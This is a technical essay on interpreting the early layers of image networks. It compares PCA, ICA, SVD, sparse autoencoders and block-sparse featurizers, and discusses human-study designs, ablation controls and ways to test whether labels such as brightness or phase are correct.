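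Comparisons with untrained networks can show a large effect of training in the later layers of image networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from the second-to-last layer of each of 162 models and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the bottom of the scale. This agreement between later layers therefore does not come largely from the photographs, though agreement between first layers may.

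Some studies found that untrained networks match or beat trained ones at predicting activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces one such result to how the analysis normalised brain responses. Differences in overall response strength between images dominated the comparison, particularly for the untrained network. In a second dataset with eight people, the untrained network never beat the trained one under the standard normalisation. PCA is also sensitive to scale, so a comparison of trained and untrained first layers should use the same channel scaling for both, and preferably report the results with and without it.

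## Tests against known features and other decompositions

Comparing trained and untrained networks helps separate the effects of training from those of the photographs, but it doesn't show whether a label such as "phase" is correct. To check that, we need a layer whose features we already know. In 2020, Dey and colleagues tried their method on an artificial layer whose filters they had designed, and on the first two layers of InceptionV1, which other researchers had catalogued by hand.

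### An artificial bank of Gabor filters

The artificial layer has 28 greyscale Gabor filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time. Each filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²)/(2σ²)) · cos(2πfx′ + ψ).

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after rotation by angle θ, f is the frequency, ψ is the phase, and the envelope width σ is 2 pixels. For each filter, Dey and colleagues drew f at random from 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel, θ from 0 to 90 degrees, and ψ from −90 to 90 degrees. Since the filters differ only in frequency, angle and phase, a good method should recover those three properties.

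Of four methods tried on the layer's activations, only independent component analysis (ICA) recovered frequency, phase and angle. PCA recovered frequency and phase but not angle. Non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding (a method for data that lie on a curved surface) recovered none of the three. The results were the same with three components as with six.

The "known answer" is somewhat uncertain. The design of the bank fixes how the filters differ from each other, but whether the activations vary mainly along the same three properties also depends on the pictures.

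The ranges also make the PCA result rather surprising. With this envelope, a filter tuned to 0.2 cycles per pixel still responds to stripes at 0.3 with about 45% of its full strength, so all 28 filters respond to much the same frequencies. But a filter tuned to vertical stripes hardly responds to horizontal ones. Angle should therefore be easier to find than frequency, yet PCA did not reveal it. PCA may have spread angle over several components, mixed with other properties, or a person looking at optimised images may not be able to identify these properties reliably.

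The bank also lacks the paired negative filters of trained networks, because its phases span only half a cycle.

### The catalogue of InceptionV1's channels

The seven expected properties for InceptionV1 came from the hand-made catalogue, which sorts 1,056 channels in the first five layers into families. The first layer has 64 channels, of which 28 are Gabor filters. Dey and colleagues looked for all seven properties in the first two layers, using 16 components in each.

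| Expected property | Gabor bank: PCA | Gabor bank: ICA | First layer: PCA | First layer: ICA | Second layer: PCA | Second layer: ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Angle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green–purple | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orange–blue | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
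| Green–red | – | – | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blue–red | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PCA missed stripe angle only in the artificial bank and stripe frequency only in InceptionV1's first layer, so it does not consistently fail on stripes. Green–red is the only property it missed in both layers where Dey and colleagues looked for it.

ICA's perfect score is encouraging, but Dey and colleagues judged the matches themselves, at about two minutes per component, and they knew what they hoped to find. The catalogue is also an imperfect standard. Its compilers call the families ad hoc and some of them categories of convenience, and they describe InceptionV1's first-layer filters as messier than those of other networks. The compilers also sorted single channels, so a component that showed a real feature missing from those families, such as overall brightness, would not have counted as a match.

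The results for frequency and angle probably depend on the ReLU as well. Before the ReLU, a component's ends are negatives of each other, so it can reverse stripes but cannot make them finer or turn them. After the ReLU it can do either, because channel outputs cannot be negative. For example, if one channel responds to coarse stripes and another to fine ones, the difference between their outputs runs from coarse to fine. The 2020 results probably come from activations after the ReLU, so they give no reason to expect frequency or angle components in the pre-ReLU patch rows for AlexNet.

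### One space, two sets of axes

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed angle because its components must be perpendicular, while those of ICA need not be. That is part of the explanation, but scikit-learn, the software library they used, shows that the two methods are more closely related than this suggests.

According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.fastica*, the function first whitens the data by projecting it onto the leading n principal components and rescaling it, then applies a square n × n "unmixing" matrix. An older edition of the documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.FastICA*, also lists whitening as the default. So unless Dey and colleagues changed that setting, their 16 independent components span the same 16-dimensional space as their 16 principal components, and a patch's scores on one set determine its scores on the other.

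The 16 principal components of InceptionV1's first layer therefore contained the frequency and green–red information that ICA found, but no single component isolated it clearly enough for a viewer to recognise it. The same holds for angle in the artificial bank, even with only three components. Both methods miss any property that lies outside the leading components.

Whitening makes the variance of the scores equal in every direction, so ICA chooses directions along which the scores are far from normally distributed, as scikit-learn's *FastICA on 2D point clouds* explains. These directions are perpendicular in the whitened space but not necessarily in the original one.

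The two-channel layer from the opening section shows what this does. Its principal components have variances of 9 and 1, so whitening divides the scores by 3 and by 1. ICA then turns the axes by 45 degrees:

| Patch | PCA score 1 | PCA score 2 | ICA score 1 | ICA score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly light | 4.24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Evenly dark | −4.24 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lighter on the left | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
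| Lighter on the right | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | 1 |

Unlike the principal-component scores, the ICA scores are fully independent in this sample. Among patches that score 1 on the first ICA axis, the second score is 1 as often as it is −1. One unit along the first axis adds 2 to channel L and 1 to channel R, and one unit along the second adds 1 to L and 2 to R. These directions are only 37 degrees apart. An analyst would probably call them "light on the left" and "light on the right".

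If the list of expected properties had contained brightness and polarity, PCA would have found both and ICA neither, but ICA would have scored higher if the list had contained the light level of each half. The scores in the 2020 tests depend on the list in the same way, and ICA may have done better partly because the list came from channel families. A channel's filter usually has one angle and one frequency, and ICA tends to produce such filters even from photographs alone. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, report that Bell and Sejnowski obtained oriented filters by applying ICA to natural scenes in 1997, and that Wang and colleagues later obtained oriented edges with dark–light, yellow–blue and red–green contrasts. ICA on a trained first layer therefore needs an untrained control as much as PCA does.

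Another problem is that the four colour pairs overlap. Uniform colours have only three dimensions (red, green and blue). Brightness takes up one, leaving two for hue, so before the ReLU, PCA cannot give each of four uniform colour contrasts its own component. A contrast between green and red lies between the green–purple and orange–blue axes. If PCA finds those two, it has already represented green–red as a mixture of them, so the absence of green–red from the list of matches is not a serious failure.

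ICA also has practical drawbacks. Its components have no natural order of importance, because scikit-learn by default rescales them all to equal variance and starts the search from random numbers. The labels "first" and "sixth" on the ICA components that Dey and colleagues illustrate therefore don't reflect importance. Each component also has two different lists of channel weights, one giving the direction to move in and the other used to compute the score. In the example, the direction is (2, 1), while the score is 0.67 times L's deviation from its mean minus 0.33 times R's. For a principal component of length 1, the two lists are identical. The effective filter of an ICA component has to use the score weights, but Dey and colleagues based their images on the direction.

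### Synthetic images with one changing factor

A cleaner test controls the pictures instead of the filters. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, rendered images in which they varied chosen factors, such as an object's colour, position, viewpoint or lighting, and fed them to three networks, including AlexNet. Since they knew each image's settings, they could measure how much of the variation in the activations each factor caused:

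1. For each value of a factor, average the activations over all settings of the other factors, and subtract the overall mean.
2. Add up these averages for all the factors. What they fail to reproduce is the residual, which reflects combinations of factors.
3. Divide the variance of each part by the total. When every combination of settings appears, the parts are uncorrelated and the shares add up to 100%.

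In one experiment, a black rectangle of fixed area changed position and shape on a white background. Because these two factors were known in advance, no one had to infer them from images. In AlexNet's last pooling layer, position accounted for 49.8% of the variance and shape for 9.5%. Two layers later, position accounted for 33.9% and shape for 37.0%.

They also showed the networks 1,331 images of a single uniform colour, spaced evenly over red, green and blue values, and ran PCA on the activations. In a late layer of AlexNet, the leading components arranged the colours much like a hue wheel, with more room for blues and greens than for reds and violets. In the VGG network they studied, the first component resembled saturation, and the wheel appeared in the second and third components. All three networks needed about 20 components to explain 95% of the variance, although only three numbers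 defined each image.

Aubry and Russell studied only the upper layers, but a first layer is linear before the ReLU, so we can predict its result algebraically. Images of uniform colour can produce at most three components. Evenly spaced red, green and blue values are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the components would depend only on the filters. They would then show which colour contrasts the first layer emphasises, without the influence of the statistics of photographs.

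The same approach would work for phase. Someone could slide a striped pattern across a patch and plot the component's score. Before the ReLU, the plot must be a sine curve or flat, and the height of the curve measures how strongly the component responds to stripes of that frequency and angle. For a true brightness component, the plot should be almost flat for any stripes. Harris and colleagues used a similar approach for single channels in 2,490 trained networks, far too many to label by eye. They recorded how each channel's response changed with the pattern and colour of the stimulus, and automatically sorted channels by whether some stimuli raised the response above a baseline and others lowered it below.

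However, the layer can respond to a property that receives none of the variance. Suppose the striped patterns have contrasts of 1, 2 and 3 and appear equally often at every phase. Responses at opposite phases cancel, so the average response is the same at all three contrasts, and contrast receives 0% of the variance. Phase receives 86%, and the residual 14%. The layer does respond to contrast, but contrast only scales the response to phase, so it has no separate effect to measure.

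### Singular vectors of the weights

It is also possible to leave out the images altogether. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, flatten each filter into a row of a matrix and apply the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix as

W = U D Vᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular pixel patterns, the columns of U are the matching directions in activation space, and D holds the singular values. If a patch equals one of the pixel patterns, the layer turns it into the matching activation direction multiplied by the corresponding singular value. For any other patch, Praggastis and colleagues define the *signal* along a pattern as the singular value times the dot product of patch and pattern. The first layer of their example, a small network for handwritten digits, has 32 channels but only nine singular vectors, because its greyscale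 filters measure 3 by 3 pixels.

The squared singular values are the squared gains of the theory section, and the activation directions are the principal components that PCA would find if all pixels varied independently by the same amount. Pixels in photographs don't vary this way, so singular value decomposition and PCA on photographs can rank the same patterns very differently. In the theory section's invented layer, the singular values are 0.24 for brightness, 0.63 for each set of stripes and 0.95 for blue–yellow. Blue–yellow comes first and brightness last, the reverse of their order in the activation components.

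Praggastis and colleagues argue that the patterns with the largest singular values are the most important to the network, partly because earlier work suggests that the ReLU removes weaker signals. But a large singular value only means that the layer would amplify a pattern if it occurred. In the example, brightness has a small gain but still produces the largest activations, because the lighting of photographs varies so much. Chowers and Weiss found that trained networks respond weakly to the broadest patterns, so an SVD of a real first layer would probably rank brightness low and stripes of intermediate frequency high.

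It would not determine phase either. Praggastis and colleagues note that when singular values are equal, only the space spanned by the patterns is unique. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency are likely to have nearly equal singular values. They also count a pattern as significant for an image only if its average signal is large and positive, because they found positive correlations more informative. This rule complicates tests of polarity and colour contrast, because singular vectors, like principal components, have arbitrary signs.

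### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than the layer has channels, unlike PCA and SVD. Its training penalises activity, so only a few of these directions are active for any one patch.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on each of InceptionV1's first five layers. The first-layer autoencoder learned 128 directions, twice the number of channels. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, favouring those with large activations because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce small ones. PCA on this sample would probably give different components from PCA on a random sample.

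In the second layer, the autoencoder learned a direction that responds to a gradient from light to dark. The catalogue's compilers could not classify the channel that contributes most to this direction. The autoencoder split that channel's activity into brightness gradients at various angles, a colour contrast, and Gabor-like stripes that the channel detects regardless of their exact position. This mixture illustrates why a single channel can be hard to name. Gorton presents such cases as examples and does not claim to have tested systematically how common they are.

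The result also depends on the strength of the penalty. One channel in the fifth layer responds to curves in two quite different orientations. The autoencoder split it into one direction for each orientation and a third that responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the third direction weakened and the other two grew stronger, so the third may have been an artefact of the settings.

An autoencoder whose activities cannot be negative would probably split each of a first layer's components into two directions, such as one for each polarity of an edge, or one for blue and one for orange. Belsten and colleagues similarly found separate vectors for red and green with sparse coding. Phase would need more than two directions, because the possible phases form a circle. With four directions spaced a quarter-cycle apart, a phase can be as far as 45 degrees from the nearest direction, which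 can then reproduce only half of the pattern's squared length. With eight evenly spaced directions, the worst case rises to 85%. An analyst could then mistake eight directions that represent one property for eight separate features.

### Block-sparse subspaces

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the directions into blocks because of this kind of fragmentation. Its *block-sparse featurizers* approximate an activation vector as the sum of contributions from a few blocks, each of which can use all of its directions at once, with positive or negative coordinates. The length of a block's coordinate vector measures how strongly a feature is present, and the position within the block describes which version is present.

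The first test of the method used artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Three versions of the method recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a ceiling of 99%. The method assumes that data have this additive structure, so the test checks that it works under favourable conditions and is not evidence that networks have the same structure.

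InceptionV1's curve detectors are a harder test. Each of these channels responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations, and Gorton's autoencoder added directions that filled gaps between them. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with blocks of 16 dimensions and showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation. A single block stayed active throughout, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the curve turned. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the loop's variance. The wave that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which may explain why some curve channels respond to both. Since enough waves can describe any closed loop, Fel and colleagues also compared the result with a random baseline, and the block clearly differed from it.

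These curves appear deeper in the network than the first layer, but phase has the same circular form. A block-sparse featurizer might assign a two-dimensional block to stripes of one frequency and angle, with the length of the coordinate vector giving their contrast and its direction giving their phase. Fel and colleagues cite an older, related method, independent subspace analysis, which learned groups of filters from natural images. It combined the filters in each group into one measure of strength that, like the responses of some cells in the visual cortex, hardly changes with phase. Their own method also keeps the position within the group. Colour could form a similar block, with direction giving hue and length giving saturation, though this is a guess. If photographs contain a few hues far more often than the hues between them, separate directions might describe colour just as well.

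This method also uses PCA. Any rotation of the axes within a block describes the same contributions equally well, so Fel and colleagues run PCA on those contributions to choose axes for display.

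## Human studies and ablation

In 2025, Dey and colleagues showed AlexNet's patch rows to 22 people to test whether they could make sense of what they saw along the displayed axes. They also measured how much of the activation variance the components explain and how much accuracy the network loses without them. Components mostly did better than channels, but a component can do well on all three measures and still have the wrong label.

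### Telling an ordered row from a shuffled one

Participants saw two versions of the same patch row, one in its true order and one randomly shuffled, and chose the one with a coherent transition from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. Dey and colleagues found that participants did better on average with components than with channels in every layer of AlexNet. The gaps were largest in conv2, the second convolutional layer, and in fc1 and fc2, two later layers where each channel depends on the whole image. Components had a smaller advantage in the first layer, which is unsurprising because many first-layer channels are striped or colour-contrast filters that people can already interpret fairly easily.

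Dey and colleagues reason that people can't interpret the component if they can't tell which version is random. The test is therefore a minimum requirement, because someone can pass it and still mislabel the change.

The two-channel layer from the opening section provides an example. Channel L outputs the average brightness of a patch's left half. A row for L keeps channel R at its mean of 5 and moves L from 2 to 8:

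| Target (L, R) | Nearest patch |
|---|---|
| (2, 5) | Lighter on the right |
| (3.5, 5) | Lighter on the right |
| (5, 5) | Either edge patch (tied) |
| (6.5, 5) | Lighter on the left |
| (8, 5) | Lighter on the left |

L doesn't detect edges, although this row has a clear order and most people would say it shows an edge reversing polarity. The evenly light patch has the highest L in the sample, 8, but it doesn't appear in the row because it is 3 units from the last target, while the patch that is lighter on the left is only 2.24 units away.

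The same example suggests that the display puts channels at a disadvantage. L and R usually rise and fall together, so no patch comes close to a target with a very high L and an average R. Component scores are uncorrelated, so this is less of a problem for component rows. The outermost targets for component 1, (2, 2) and (8, 8), coincide with real patches. Some of the components' advantage in the user study may therefore come from how the rows select patches.

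Repeated patches could also reveal the correct row. With one patch per column, all copies of a patch are adjacent in the true order, but shuffling tends to separate them, so a participant could choose the row with identical neighbours and ignore what the patches show. Removing duplicates before shuffling would prevent this.

It would be useful to add rows for random directions, to show how much visible order the procedure produces for an arbitrary axis. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) made a similar comparison in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. It counted the distinct visual concepts that individual channels detected, then rotated the axes at random and found that the rotated axes detected 80% fewer. So the channels in that layer are far easier to interpret than arbitrary directions, even if principal components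 are easier still.

### Predicting the response to a new image

In one harder test, participants looked at images that strongly activate a channel and then predicted which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing natural images and 82% after seeing synthetic ones, made by the kind of optimisation that Dey and colleagues used in 2020. If people either know the answer or guess at random, they knew it in 84% and 64% of trials.

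Natural images had the advantage in most layers, for both experts and lay people. This is good evidence for switching from optimised images to real patches, as the 2025 article did. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for natural images and 65% for synthetic ones, which suggests that a patch row should show several patches at each point.

In a related experiment, participants chose which of two altered versions of an image would activate a channel more. They did better with synthetic reference images than with none, but no better than with alternatives such as natural images. It is important to compare people who have seen an explanation with people who haven't, because some answers are easy to guess from the altered images alone.

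In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared sets of directions in two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, through three online experiments with a total of 481 people. They judged how interpretable a set was by how reliably people could recognise a common pattern in the images that most activate a direction and generalise it to new images. Directions learned by dictionary methods, such as sparse autoencoders and non-negative matrix factorisation, were consistently more interpretable than channels.

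The advantage grew in deeper layers, so these experiments also give less reason to abandon channels in layers near the input. They used many more participants and a more demanding test than the AlexNet study. However, they support dictionary methods rather than PCA specifically, and a dictionary can have more directions than the layer has channels. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when participants judged dictionary directions.

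Most of these experiments concern strong activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that lower activations account for most of a channel's causal effect, and that the inputs producing them are often very different from the top images and can't be reliably predicted from them. People could therefore do well on the images that activate a channel most strongly and still misunderstand what it does most of the time.

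After the ReLU, or in a deeper layer, what someone learns at the ends of a component may not hold in the middle. This is less of a problem in a first layer before the ReLU, because the component's effective filter stays the same along its length, even though the typical photographs may look different at different points.

### How many components explain the variance?

Dey and colleagues call an explanation complete if it accurately reflects what the network does. One of their measures of completeness is the share of activation variance that a set of directions explains. In fc1, which has 4,096 channels, explaining 80% of the variance takes the leading 42 components (about 1%) or the 2,782 channels with the highest variance (68%).

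Components always do at least as well in this comparison, because no set of k perpendicular directions has more total variance than the leading k principal components. But the gap would be zero if the channels were uncorrelated, so such a large gap means that many channels in fc1 vary together.

But the count overstates how many channels are needed to reconstruct the activations, because it includes only each channel's own variance, not the variance it predicts in other channels. In the two-channel layer, L has 50% of the variance by this measure, while component 1 has 90%. Yet the best linear prediction of R from L explains 3.2 of R's 5 units of variance, so knowing L accounts for 8.2 of the 10 units, or 82%. Since the channels in fc1 are strongly correlated, a well-chosen set of far fewer than 2,782 might predict the rest quite well.

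The gap must be smaller in the first layer, because at most 52 of the PyTorch version's 64 channels are needed to reach 80% of the variance, even if all have equal variance. Training also partly whitens the patches, which makes the component variances more equal. Explaining much of the first layer with a few components therefore saves less work than it does in fc1, and studying all 64 channels is feasible anyway.

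Some evidence suggests that a component's variance is related to when the network learns it. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner tracked the components and channels of a ResNet-50 as it learned to classify ImageNet. High-variance components settled after about one pass through the training images and others settled later, while the channels showed no such order. Components are therefore a natural way to describe how the network develops, but those that settle early aren't necessarily more important for recognising objects, because gradient descent can learn high-variance patterns first whatever the labels are.

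### Ablation and the size of what is removed

The other measure of completeness is *ablation*, which means removing part of a network's activity and measuring how much worse the network performs. Dey and colleagues removed components one after another from each AlexNet layer, in descending and then in ascending order of variance, and did the same with channels. They recorded how often the network's first choice for an ImageNet photograph was correct. For "most layers", removing the highest-variance components hurt accuracy more than removing the highest-variance channels.

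A label like "brightness" describes what changes a component's score, while ablation measures what happens to the output when the score is missing. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) distinguishes these two questions for individual channels and notes that they require different evaluation methods. *BEAN* (2019) provides evidence that the answers can differ. It removed groups of channels that responded most strongly to a particular digit from LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits. With conventional training, it found no clear relationship between the channels' selectivity and their importance to overall performance.

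Ablating components has a further complication, because high-variance directions contain more of the signal. Suppose the ablation replaces a component's score s with zero, its average. The activation vector changes from a to

a − sv.

Since v has length 1, the squared size of the change is s², and its average over the sample is the component's variance, λ. In the two-channel layer, the average squared change is 9 when component 1 is removed and 5 when channel L is fixed at its mean. Even if the network were equally sensitive to every direction, removing component 1 would disturb it more than fixing channel L would.

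For small changes, removing a direction has an average squared effect on an output of roughly λq, where λ is the activation variance along the direction and q is the average squared slope of the output along it. This assumes that the score and the slope vary independently. In the theory section's invented layer, brightness has a variance of 6 and blue–yellow has a variance of 3.6. If q is 1 for brightness and 1.5 for blue–yellow, the average squared effect is 6 for removing brightness and 5.4 for removing blue–yellow. Ablation therefore ranks brightness first, although the network is more sensitive to an equal change in blue–yellow.

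Plotting accuracy against the variance removed, instead of the number of directions removed, is a partial control. In fc1, this compares accuracy without 42 components to accuracy without 2,782 channels, since each set accounts for 80% of the variance. But removing those channels still eliminates two-thirds of the layer's dimensions, while removing the components leaves almost all of them intact.

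A cleaner control would keep every direction and shift the activation vectors a fixed distance along one of them, forwards for some images and backwards for others. This would allow changes of equal size to be compared across components, channels and random directions. If shifts along the leading components still caused the most damage, the network would be unusually sensitive to those components, and their high variance could not fully explain the damage from removing them.

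The network's gradients, the slopes of a later quantity with respect to the activations, provide a more direct measure. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that PCA and similar methods are likely to find "features of the activations, not features of the model", because they look at a layer in isolation and ignore how the rest of the network uses it. A reader's comment on it describes a small example in which PCA on the gradients finds the direction that the model uses. An analyst could calculate q for each of AlexNet's components in the same way and report it beside the variance.

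### Removing brightness from the first layer

"Most layers" leaves room for exceptions, and the first layer is a plausible one. If its filters share eigenvectors with the patches, removing an activation component before the ReLU has the same effect as removing the matching patch component u from every patch:

W(p − (u · (p − p̄))u) + b.

If the highest-variance component encodes uniform brightness, removing it has much the same effect as subtracting each patch's average, and leaves edges in place. Objects may remain quite recognisable afterwards, in which case removing this component could do less harm than removing a channel that detects edges.

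On the other hand, the change would affect many channels at once and could push some of them across the ReLU's threshold at zero. Later layers were never trained on activations like these, so accuracy could collapse even if brightness contains little information about the object.

Retraining the later layers after the ablation would help distinguish these explanations. Deep VGG networks cope with frozen random filters. If AlexNet similarly recovered without its brightness component, the original drop in accuracy would show that the trained network relied on the component, but not that the task requires it.

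### Testing a label

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt (2020) warn that visual inspection can become a Rorschach test that reinforces a researcher's biases. They still accept the use of intuition and pictures. A picture can suggest a hypothesis to test with other methods, but the researcher has to specify in advance what result would count against it.

Their main example is *saliency methods*, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues found that many of these methods produced nearly identical pictures after they replaced the network's weights with random ones or trained it on shuffled labels. The pictures also often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. In a separate experiment, saliency maps did not help people predict the behaviour of a network that answers questions about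 images. A later study found only a weak improvement on new images. Patch rows call for the same caution, because even a random first layer produces rows that run clearly from dark to light.

A label can first be tested by how well it predicts the scores of patches that were not used to choose it. Before looking at the scores, an analyst writes down how to calculate the property the label names, such as a patch's average brightness. The analyst then measures how much of the variance in the scores this property predicts and compares the result with those for rival labels, such as blueness. In 2020, Dey and colleagues suggested something similar as future work, using Broden, a dataset for linking directions to specific visual concepts.

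This catches some labels that pass the shuffled-row test. In the theory section's fully whitened layer, one component mixed brightness and blue–yellow equally. Its patch row goes mostly from dark to light, so people would probably recognise the correct order and call the component brightness. But brightness and blue–yellow each account for 50% of the variance of its score.

A label can pass the prediction test because the property it names happens to vary with the score in photographs. It therefore also needs the numerical test suggested earlier for brightness, which is to change only the named property and measure the score. The table extends this test to three of the usual labels in a first layer before the ReLU.

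| Label | Change that should affect the score | Changes that should have little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adding the same amount to every pixel | Tinting at constant brightness; adding balanced grey stripes |
| Phase | Sliding stripes of the relevant width and angle | Changing uniform brightness; tinting the whole patch |
| Blue–orange contrast | Shifting the patch from orange to blue at constant brightness | Changing uniform brightness; adding balanced grey stripes |

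The changes in the last column are useful tests because they can prove a label wrong. Reversing a patch's light and dark stripes would be a poor test of "phase", because replacing any patch with its negative flips the sign of its score on every component. For a fair comparison, all the added patterns should have the same length, and the analyst should decide beforehand how small an effect counts as "little".

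Both tests are necessary, as the theory section's example of an untrained layer with 96 random filters shows. Brightness predicts nearly all the variance of the leading score, but the effective filter looks mostly like noise. Adding a patch of that noise changes the score about 1.7 times as much as adding a uniform pattern of the same length. "Brightness" therefore describes well how the score varies across photographs but leaves out much of what the component responds to.

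People could take the prediction test too. One group would see the patch row, another only the label, and a third neither. All three would choose which of two unseen patches has the higher score. If the label is good, the second group should do about as well as the first, and both should beat the third. The most informative pairs are those for which rival labels lead to different choices, such as a white patch and a darker blue one. Random pairs from photographs would include many in which one patch is lighter and every plausible label leads to the same choice.

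Sometimes no single word describes a component accurately. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes each channel as a weighted combination of concepts and tests the description by predicting activations on unseen inputs. A component could be labeled the same way, for example as mostly brightness with some blueness. In the first layer, an analyst could fit these named patterns to the component's effective filter and report how much of the filter remains unexplained.

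The scoring method needs testing as well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts many existing methods in one mathematical framework and proposes two sanity checks for them. A simple check here would be to swap the component labels, calling the brightness component "phase" and the phase component "brightness". If the scores barely fall, they are not measuring whether the labels are right.
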